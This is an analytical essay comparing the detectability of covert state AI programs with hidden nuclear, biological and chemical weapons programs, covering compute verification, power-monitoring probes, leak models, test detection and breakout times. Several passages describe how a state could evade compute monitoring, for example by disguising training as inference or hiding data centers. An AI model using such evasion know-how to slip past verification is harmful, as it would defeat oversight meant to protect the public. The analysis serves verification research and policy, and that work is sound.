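The sensor layer works like a nuclear material balance. Inspectors estimate how much computing a site has done, then subtract what the declared jobs should have needed. If they can account for 95 percent of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5 percent would come to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days, nearly half the amount used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

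Baker and his co-authors also point out that a state that cheats will target the weakest part of the system. If checks inside known data centers become good enough, a state will have more reason to build a hidden one, just as careful nuclear accounting pushed states toward secret plants.

### The tools in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

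Some of these tools have reached the pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo describes two projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its own pilot uses network taps on one rack of H200s and repeats some of the rack's calculations to check that the results match what the operator declared. At the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks on racks of H100 servers and publishes its findings, including failures. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for rivals in which neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment.

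*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports work on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. Such a proof would not show what else the chips had been doing.

None of these tools is ready to support a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is not an expert, writes that a ban on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists, so rules based on training compute depend on what companies report about themselves. The power studies are consistent with this, because detecting that a site is training a model is much easier than measuring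 how much computing the training used.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that inspectors could check some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could avoid the need for new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. That may be the quickest option, but it would make the conflict Daley describes between assurance and secrecy especially severe.

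### Why the host has to agree

Gargiulo and Kulp write that an observer can read their probe without the operator's cooperation, by which they mean that the operator cannot falsify the reading through software. Someone still has to attach the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor it continuously on site.

Outsiders could not get the same information from a distance. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter that averaged power over one second detected only about a third of undisguised training. Ordinary electricity records usually give totals for 15 minutes or an hour, so they would not show the rhythm.

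If a state has joined an agreement, its refusal to admit inspectors can itself count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear inspections. A refusal by a state outside the agreement reveals very little. These tools don't work against such a state, which leaves only national intelligence.

Rented chips are an exception, because monitoring them requires the consent of whoever runs the data center, not of the customer's government. When Chinese developers rent chips abroad, the cloud companies can monitor those chips even if Beijing has signed no agreement. Rahman and Tajdari designed their method partly for this situation, in which a customer can disguise a job but cannot alter the chip's readings.

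### Forbidden work that looks like inference

Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and an update makes successful behavior more likely. The attempts are inference and can take up much of the training run. An AI system that automates research by writing code or planning experiments also runs as inference, just as it would for a paying customer.

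The published tests provide little evidence about such work. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of them reinforcement learning, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated only training in which the chips stay synchronized. Their detectors might do worse on a run that consisted mainly of inference.

Limits on training compute also become less useful. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* says policymakers adopted these limits because models improved with more training compute. A model that gives better answers with more inference can become more capable without further training. But Forethought notes that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

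The distinction between training and inference still has some value, because reinforcement learning eventually has to change the model. An agreement could require every output to come from a fixed model declared by the owner. Inspectors would repeat a random sample of the calculations and look for results that the declared model could not have produced. If 1 percent of outputs came from another model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The check works only if the taps capture everything that leaves the chips.

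Checks that data centers are running only inference could support a complete pause in training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on them alone. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but would allow some training to continue.

Neither approach would show whether a permitted model was helping to design its successor. Amodo suggests that companies could at least prove that the model they use for their own AI research has passed agreed tests. To find out what the model was working on, inspectors would have to read its outputs, which may contain a company's most valuable secrets, or question the people who use those outputs.

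## How many people each kind of program needs

Insiders, or information stolen from them, helped expose at least four covert nuclear programs, Iraq's VX and the Soviet Novichok agents. If covert AI development needed fewer people, outsiders would have fewer chances to discover it this way. But published headcounts are hard to compare, because some cover a single laboratory and others include every miner and bricklayer. A fair comparison counts three groups separately: people who know what a program is for, people who only build or run its sites, and outside suppliers.

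### Counting the workers

The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to count the workforce behind the first atomic bombs. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. That figure excludes everyone who had already left, and turnover at the big sites was high. At Hanford, where the project made plutonium, a fifth of the construction workers left each month. The project's contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that they made about 485,000 of these before the war ended, which would be roughly one American in 250. The number of people may be lower, because anyone who quit and came back would count twice.

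Few of these people knew what they were making. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, an article on why people joined the project, only officials and top scientists knew. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge uranium enrichment site, asked in his job interview what the work would be and learned only that it was secret. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most, or under 2 percent of the peak workforce.

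Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet atomic program involved about 600,000 people in total, but he doesn't give their source. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) quotes a 1950 CIA estimate that 330,000 to 460,000 people were working in the program at the time. More than three-quarters of them were miners, and only 5,000 to 8,000 worked in research.

The Soviet biological weapons program was smaller but still employed tens of thousands. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that the government set up in 1973, a year after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites estimates by Kenneth Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director for science. Alibek put Biopreparat's staff at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. He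 put the whole program at about 70,000, which also includes some 15,000 people at military institutes, 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture and smaller groups elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a much lower peak of 25,000 to 32,000 for military and civilian laboratories together.

South Africa built its six bombs with a far smaller team. In *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (1994), the physicist David Albright reported that the organization making the weapons had about 100 people on the program in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989, about half of whom worked directly on the bombs. These figures exclude the staff of the plant that enriched the uranium.

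AI companies sometimes name the people who worked on a model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) lists about 200, including data annotators and business staff. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists more than 3,000, some of whom may have made only small contributions.

| Program | Total counted | Likely to know the purpose | Building, operation and support | Outside suppliers |
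|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, June 1944 | 125,310 | Some of the 2,000 or so at Los Alamos, and senior staff elsewhere | Nearly everyone else | Not counted |
| Soviet atomic program, 1950 | 330,000 to 460,000 | At most 5,000 to 8,000 in research, plus officials | 70,000 to 90,000 | 255,000 to 361,000 miners |
| Biopreparat, at its height | 40,000 | At most 9,000 scientists and engineers, plus officials | About 31,000 | Not counted |
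| South Africa, bomb-making only, 1989 | 300 | At least the 150 or so working on the bombs | About 150 | Not counted |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | More than 3,000 | Nearly all | Mostly not counted | Not counted |
| DeepSeek, V3 | About 200 | Nearly all | Mostly not counted | Not counted |

The AI totals look small partly because they leave out the people who built the data centers and made the chips. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. An AI developer can buy from an existing industry whose workers don't need to know about the project, whereas a state that enriches uranium in secret has to create much of its own industry.

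The gap is much narrower if we count only people who know the program's purpose. DeepSeek's list names about a tenth as many people as worked at wartime Los Alamos, but slightly more than worked directly on South Africa's bombs. A small AI team is therefore not unusually small compared with weapons design teams. The larger difference is that the state has to employ fewer other people for an AI program.

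### What size did to secrecy

Counterintelligence agents on the Manhattan Project handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. These totals come from the project's official history, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons mentioned the energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. None of these leaks made the project public before August 1945.

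The Soviet Union still found out about the Manhattan Project, from people in the small group that knew the most. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two communist physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Hall was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American design. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, after codebreakers decrypted Soviet cables.

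The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its more than 100,000 workers, but that did not stop two well-placed physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, from passing its secrets to Stalin's government. A project with a tenth of the workforce would have been just as exposed if Fuchs and Hall had still been in it.

The Soviet biological program stayed secret much longer. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons program, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other governments learned how big the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

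Part of the explanation is that the Soviet government told each person very little. Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that the program was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal under international law. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the military planned to use the weapons, though some learned parts of the plan from military colleagues in relaxed moments.

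The closed Soviet system probably mattered as much. A scientist who could not travel freely or go to an independent newspaper had few ways to tell anyone, and Pasechnik defected during a business trip to France. The public did not learn of his defection immediately. A British newspaper first identified him in 1994, according to an earlier article by Zilinskas.

South Africa's few hundred bomb makers kept their secret until the government disclosed it. These cases suggest that the number of workers is a poor guide to how long a program stays secret. How much each insider knew, and whether a foreign government could reach that person, mattered more.

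### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes has tried to calculate how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people and years. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumes that everyone in on a secret has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a given year is:

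φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then treats φ as a steady rate, so that the chance of exposure within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gives the lowest value of p, about 4 in a million, because he counts all 30,000 NSA employees over six years. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives about 245 in a million, 60 times higher.

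Grimes corrected the formula about five weeks after publication. The original version gave wrong results when the number of people changed over time. For example, the chance that a secret had already leaked could fall as the people who knew it died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces φt with the integral of φ over the whole period, so the chance can only rise. When the number of people stays constant, both versions give the same answer.

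| People who could leak | Chance of a leak within five years, lowest p | Chance with the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

The corrected formula still slightly understates the risk for very large groups, because φ can never exceed one leak a year. If people leak independently of each other, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), which gives 87 percent instead of 81 for 100,000 people at the lowest p. The uncertainty about p matters much more. A team of 300 is almost certain to keep its secret at the lowest p but has a nearly one-in-three chance of a leak at the highest.

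The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects to most of the model's inputs. All three secrets came out, so they can't be used to estimate how many secrets never do. Grimes also counts everyone in an institution, though only some employees knew the secret. If 1,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, p would be 30 times higher. Grimes's lowest p is therefore suitable for a program's entire staff, but too low for a small team whose members all know the purpose.

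Hagen also objects to the dates. Grimes starts the Tuskegee case in 1947 because he considers the study unethical from the point when penicillin was withheld, but the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932. Counting from 1932 makes the case last 40 years instead of 25. This lowers the estimate of p from that case to about 2.6 in a million, well below the value Grimes presents as the best case for conspirators.

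A leak may also change nothing. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees also raised concerns, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Mirzayanov's first warning about the Soviet nerve agents had likewise drawn little response.

For covert state programs, the most serious omissions from Grimes's formula are foreign spies and punishment. He deliberately leaves out exposure by outsiders, so the formula doesn't account for a rival intercepting messages or breaking into computers. He also uses the same leak probability, p, for everyone, however dangerous it is to talk. Manhattan Project employees who mishandled secrets usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act, while a Soviet weapons scientist risked much harsher punishment.

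Biopreparat provides a rough test. If it had employed 40,000 people throughout the years from 1973 to 1989, even the lowest p would imply a 91 percent chance of a leak before Pasechnik defected. Counting only the 9,000 scientists and engineers lowers the chance to 44 percent. Both figures are too high, since the staff was presumably smaller in the early years, and a single case cannot disprove a probability estimate. Still, it suggests that a harsh and closed state can keep secrets better than Grimes's lowest p implies.

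### Researchers who go quiet

People can also reveal a secret project by no longer publishing their work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

AI researchers may be easier to follow than physicists were then. Scher's estimate of tens of thousands would fall to thousands if it counted only technical staff at the leading AI companies, and rise to tens of millions if it counted every software engineer. Many researchers publish under their own names and list their jobs on networking sites. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, and found that over half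 had never left China to study or work. An intelligence agency could keep a similar list for every leading laboratory and notice if 30 people on it disappeared from public view at once.

When researchers stop publishing, however, it is weaker evidence of a secret project now than it was in 1942. Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher who stops publishing may only have changed jobs. Suppose an agency tracks 20,000 researchers. If 1,000 stop publishing in a year for ordinary reasons and another 200 stop because a covert project recruited them, only one in six of those who stopped would belong to the project. The recruits would stand out much more if they shared a rare specialty or left the same few employers within a month. If the project were inside a known company, they might not appear to have left their jobs at all.

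Recruitment also creates witnesses. If half the people a project approaches decline, recruiting a team of 200 leaves 200 outsiders who know they were approached. Refusals should be more common if the work is illegal. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

Governments could also pay people to come forward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Scher suggests that offers of asylum could cover a whistleblower's family too.

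The American program works in a country where an employee can call a lawyer. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government might physically or digitally cut its staff off from outside contact. They propose that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, which requires the host's consent. Scher also proposes that, under an agreement, five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that their organization is doing no forbidden research. A cheating company would then have to deceive those employees or persuade all of them to lie.

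None of these measures would have helped much against Biopreparat, whose staff worked for a government that did not intend to let inspectors in. They would be most useful against companies in fairly open countries, and against covert projects that depend on researchers who can still travel.

### When AI does the work

AI systems already do some work that researchers would otherwise do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It does not mean that the company could manage with a quarter fewer researchers.

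Even if it did, the effect on secrecy would be modest. A team of 300 would shrink to 222, and its chance of a leak within five years, using Grimes's highest value of p, would fall from 30 percent to 23 percent. But if AI did nine-tenths of the work, the remaining 30 people would have only about a 4 percent chance of a leak.

Automating an AI project would also replace researchers and engineers who understand exactly what they are building, whereas better machinery at Oak Ridge would mainly have replaced operators who did not know what the plant was for. A foreign intelligence service would then have fewer knowledgeable people to recruit, and fewer researchers would disappear from public view.

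But the people who remained would each know more, since a team of 30 is hard to divide into groups that know nothing of each other's work. A single spy like Klaus Fuchs could describe the whole project, and might even be able to copy the finished model, which would be worth far more to a rival than 10,000 pages of notes.

A state that replaced most of its researchers with AI systems would have fewer people to keep quiet, but those systems would leave traces of their own. If the project used a foreign company's model, its requests would pass through that company's computers. If it ran its own model, it would have more hardware to hide, because it would need chips for inference as well as for experiments and training. Small models can run on consumer hardware, as Scher notes, but thousands of copies of a leading model would need a data center.

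## Whether success shows itself: weapon tests and unreleased models

A successful nuclear program may test a weapon, and instruments on other continents can detect the explosion. Rehman expects no such signal from the first superintelligence, and he is probably right. But this difference makes a covert AI program harder to expose than a nuclear one only if tests expose nuclear programs in time, and none of the seven hidden programs described earlier was discovered through an explosion.

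### How outsiders detect a nuclear test

The worldwide network of sensor stations mentioned earlier is the International Monitoring System (IMS). The CTBTO, which runs it, is preparing for a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions to enter into force. By February 2026 the network had 307 of its planned 337 facilities in operation, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). The facilities use four methods, and the last column of the table shows where each works best, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

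| Method | What it picks up | Where it is a main method |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves traveling through rock | Underground, underwater |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound traveling through the ocean | Underwater |
| Infrasound | Sound too low for people to hear | In the air |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | Underground, underwater, in the air |

Seismic stations usually give the first sign of an underground test. Analysts locate the source by comparing when the waves reached different stations. They can often rule out an earthquake from the mixture of waves, which differs because an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other.

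A large conventional explosion can look much like a nuclear one on a seismograph, so proof that a test was nuclear usually comes from gas in the air. Splitting atoms produces radioactive xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks in the rock. Analysts use weather records to trace the gas to its source. They have only a few weeks to find it, since half of the remaining xenon-133 decays about every five days.

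According to Floyd's statement, the IMS can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Academies estimate that a state trying to muffle a test in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would still have to keep it below 1,000 tonnes to hold the chance of detection to 10 percent or less. The United States also has its own sensors, which are better than those of the IMS.

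### Six announced tests and a disputed one

The IMS has detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The first, in October 2006, yielded only about 1,000 tonnes, and many experts considered it a failure, as CBS News recounts. Although the network was only 60 percent operational, more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, found traces of xenon-133.

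More than 60 stations recorded North Korea's second nuclear test, in 2009, but the network found no radioactive trace that it could link to the explosion, according to Physics Today's *The missing radionuclides from North Korea's nuclear test* (2009). In 2013 the CTBTO sent its member governments data on the third test before North Korea announced it, and stations in Japan and Russia later detected radioactive xenon. More than 100 facilities recorded the sixth and largest test, in 2017.

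Baker knows of no major failure by this network. North Korea's six tests show that the IMS can detect an explosion of this size, but North Korea announced all of them, so they are weaker evidence of how well the network would work against a state that denied testing. There are few cases to judge that by. In May 2010, a South Korean station near the border detected two kinds of radioactive xenon although North Korea had announced no test, and researchers have disagreed about the cause.

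More recently, in February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on June 22, 2020. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied this. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) said that the IMS had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far below its limit, and that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause. An outside expert quoted by Connecticut Public (2026) could not confirm or rule out a test either.

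Once in force, the treaty would let inspectors visit a suspected test site, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. In September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to help improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

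### Bombs that nobody tested

Some nuclear weapons need no full test. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a gun-type design, which fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023) explains that a full test would have used up all the purified uranium-235 the United States then had. The scientists tested the components separately and were certain the bomb would work. They were much less sure of the plutonium bomb, which had to squeeze its core evenly from all sides, so they exploded one in New Mexico three weeks before the United States dropped another on Nagasaki.

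South Africa's six bombs were also gun-type weapons, and the Nuclear Museum notes that they needed no full-scale test. Kelley (2020) writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that officials told inspectors in 1993 the program had never used information from any nuclear test. Kelley was the only member of the inspection team cleared to examine the bomb designs.

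South Africa, however, had planned a test, and a Soviet satellite spotted the site in 1977. Engineers were about to rehearse with a device that contained no enriched uranium, because South Africa had not yet made any. Kelley thinks it probably still lacked enough for a bomb two years later. So the drilling at the site gave other governments at least two years' warning, whereas an explosion would have come only after South Africa had a bomb.

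A country can also continue a known nuclear program without test explosions. Hall (2026) reports in *30 years later* that North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017. It needs no further tests, however, to make more bombs of a design it already trusts.

### The Vela flash

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

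President Carter's advisers disagreed about whether the flash that a US satellite detected on 22 September 1979 was a nuclear explosion. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, published declassified records of the dispute. A panel of scientists working for the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. A second panel, appointed by the White House, concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. The second panel doubted that the flash was nuclear because the satellite's two sensors gave mismatched readings during the flash's second pulse, according to Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. The satellite was also more than two years past its design lifetime, and American aircraft had found no fallout.

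Other evidence pointed toward a test. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds from that day to the area around the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. De Geer and Wright (2018) add that scientists found radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep, which may have grazed under the path of the fallout.

Burr and Cohen believe that the flash was a test, most likely by Israel and possibly with South African help. The evidence now seems to favor a test, but Kelley notes that the official American position is still that it was a random event. Carter's government had reason to hope it was random because, as Burr and Cohen point out, confirming an Israeli test could have wrecked the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel that Carter had brokered six months earlier. The IMS did not exist in 1979, and its ocean and air sensors would probably give clearer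 evidence today. But governments would still have a motive to doubt unwelcome findings, and a sign of a secret AI program would be much easier to doubt than a flash that a satellite was built to detect.

### What a finished model might reveal

Chemical weapons developers can test an agent in a laboratory or on a remote range, so they don't need an event comparable to a nuclear test. AI tests are even easier to hide. Developers can run thousands of them on the chips that trained the model, and none need be visible outside the building.

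Nuclear tests alert outsiders late, but they also show how far a program has advanced. North Korea's explosions let foreign analysts follow its progress from a weak first device to a far more powerful one. The risk of detection also discourages other states from fully testing new designs. Outsiders cannot follow a hidden AI program this way, and its developers can find out how good their model is without risking exposure.

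A successful model could still become visible in several other ways, none of them automatic.

| Possible sign | What outsiders could learn | Why it might not appear |
|---|---|---|
| A released model | Its abilities, by testing it themselves | The owner may keep its best model private |
| Cyber operations | That an attacker has become faster or more skilled | Victims may notice nothing, or credit human hackers |
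| Scientific results | That a laboratory is making discoveries unusually fast | The laboratory may not publish, or may not mention AI |
| Military results | That a weapon works better than expected | Good human engineering could also explain it |
| Code or other outputs | Clues to the abilities of the model that wrote them | The owner may share too few to study, or none |

Companies already withhold models that are stronger than the ones they release, often for commercial or safety reasons. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team working on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had impressed security experts but was "not available to be tried and tested" (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He said China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

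Lohn reported that Anthropic had also withheld its full list of the software flaws Mythos had newly found, because there were too many to handle. Yet Anthropic had announced the model and was giving some organizations early access so they could improve their defenses. A government hiding a similar model would do neither, so outsiders would know even less about it than China knew about Mythos.

Unreleased models also make it hard to tell who is ahead. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. Estimates like this presumably rely on models that outsiders can use, so they could badly understate the capabilities of a country that kept its best model secret.

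Using a hidden model for cyberattacks may not reveal it, even though the attacks affect other people's computers. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, each with its own task, to attack real targets. He says outsiders know about this because the attacker used Anthropic's models. The attacks relied on familiar tools and techniques, and the AI's main contribution was to try many approaches. If the attacker had run its own models on its own chips, Anthropic would not have seen the activity, and the victims might have seen only a persistent group of hackers.

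### Whether use would give it away

For some purposes, a secret model is worth little until its owner uses it, and other governments would then see the effects. A state that wants its model to deter rivals has to let them know about it, and one that wants to earn money from a model has to sell access or products. In either case, the state chooses to give up secrecy.

Repeated use is also hard to hide. Suppose each cyber operation has a 5 percent chance of leading investigators to the model behind it. If the chances are independent, the cumulative risk of exposure passes 50 percent at the fourteenth operation and 99 percent at the ninetieth. A long campaign should therefore eventually expose the model, unless its owner learns from each investigation and becomes more careful.

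History suggests that the victims of a secret capability can feel its effects for years before they understand the cause. During the Second World War, Britain read much of the German radio traffic encrypted with the Enigma machine, and Allied commanders used what they learned. German investigators noticed suspicious losses but repeatedly decided that the machine was secure. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, had been spreading for about a year when a security company in Belarus identified it in 2010. Once researchers had a copy, they could see that a skilled and well-funded team had written it.

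Whether such a delay matters depends on what the model does in the meantime. If it helps a spy agency read more mail, a rival that finds out after a year has lost secrets but can still repair its networks and speed up its own program. If the model's first visible act is to disable the rival's defenses, the rival finds out too late to protect them. A model used to design a better model may have no effect outside its data center until the successor is finished.

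Rivals usually have longer to respond to a nuclear test, because a state that has just exploded its first bomb tends to have few others and needs time to make more. An AI developer can start running many copies of a model as soon as training ends, on chips it already has. To get an earlier warning, a rival would need someone inside the project or a copy of the model, which is why Lohn expects unreleased models to become targets for theft.

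## Nuclear breakout times and the length of an AI training run

How early a warning must come depends on how long the work takes once a state commits to it. For nuclear weapons, analysts usually express this as breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The closest equivalent for AI is the length of a training run.

### How to calculate breakout time

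Breakout time depends on how much uranium a state has, how far it has enriched that uranium, and how many centrifuges it can use. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The breakout time in days is the SWU still needed for one bomb divided by the SWU the centrifuges perform per day.

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, made this calculation for a hypothetical secret plant with 3,132 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, which together could perform about 39 SWU a day. Its figures are for five bombs, so the table shows one-fifth of each figure.

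| Starting material | Amount for one bomb | Work remaining | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,485 kg | 3,893 SWU | 99 days |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 427 kg | 1,197 SWU | 31 days |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 33 kg | 112 SWU | 3 days |

Most of the work comes early because enrichment removes uranium-238, and most of that is removed in the early stages. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. That falls to 19 kilograms at 5 percent enrichment, about 0.7 at 60 percent, and about 0.1 at 90 percent. By Iran Watch's figures, a state has done about 69 percent of the work when its uranium reaches 5 percent enrichment and about 97 percent when it reaches 60 percent.

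Before Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, its breakout time was two to three months, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The agreement raised that to at least a year. It capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent and limited the Natanz plant to 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges. At about 0.8 separative work units (SWU) each per year, those centrifuges could perform about 4,050 SWU a year, slightly more than is needed to enrich natural uranium for one bomb. Starting with the small stockpile would have saved Iran some time, but delays in rearranging the centrifuges would probably have offset part of that saving.

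The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2025), Lincy and Milhollin estimated that the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow could together perform about 130 separative work units (SWU) a day. At that rate, the 96 SWU they thought one bomb required would in theory take 18 hours.

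### Why a usable weapon takes longer

Breakout time ends when a state has enough uranium gas for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses. Engineers then have to turn the gas into metal and machine the metal into parts. They also need explosives that squeeze the core evenly and a system to detonate them. American intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that this work would take Iran about a year, and that Iran could do it while enriching the uranium. A State Department official gave much the same estimate in 2022. So while Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week, the estimated time to a bomb hardly changed. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, gave an estimate of "several months" without explaining his assumptions.

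Breakout time also depends on what counts as enough material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* argued that Iran had no breakout time left once it held 43.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains slightly more than one significant quantity. A state could use such uranium in a gun-type bomb without enriching it further, though the bomb would be larger and heavier.

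Despite these problems, breakout time is useful because it covers the stage that inspectors can see best. Work on the other parts of a bomb can be done in small laboratories, which are hard to detect. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, has said the one-year goal was meant to give governments enough time to organize an international response. Lincy and Milhollin point out that no country has ever tried to break out using inspected material and plants, probably because it would risk being discovered and attacked before it had a bomb.

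### The IAEA's time limits

The IAEA sets its own goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. They apply when a state takes a significant quantity of declared material all at once. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three:

| Goal | Type of material | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Ready for use in a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor | Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium |
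| Three months | The same material inside irradiated fuel | Plutonium in spent fuel |
| One year | Material that needs enrichment or time in a reactor first | Natural and low-enriched uranium |

These goals roughly follow the IAEA's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The agency can set longer goals for a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

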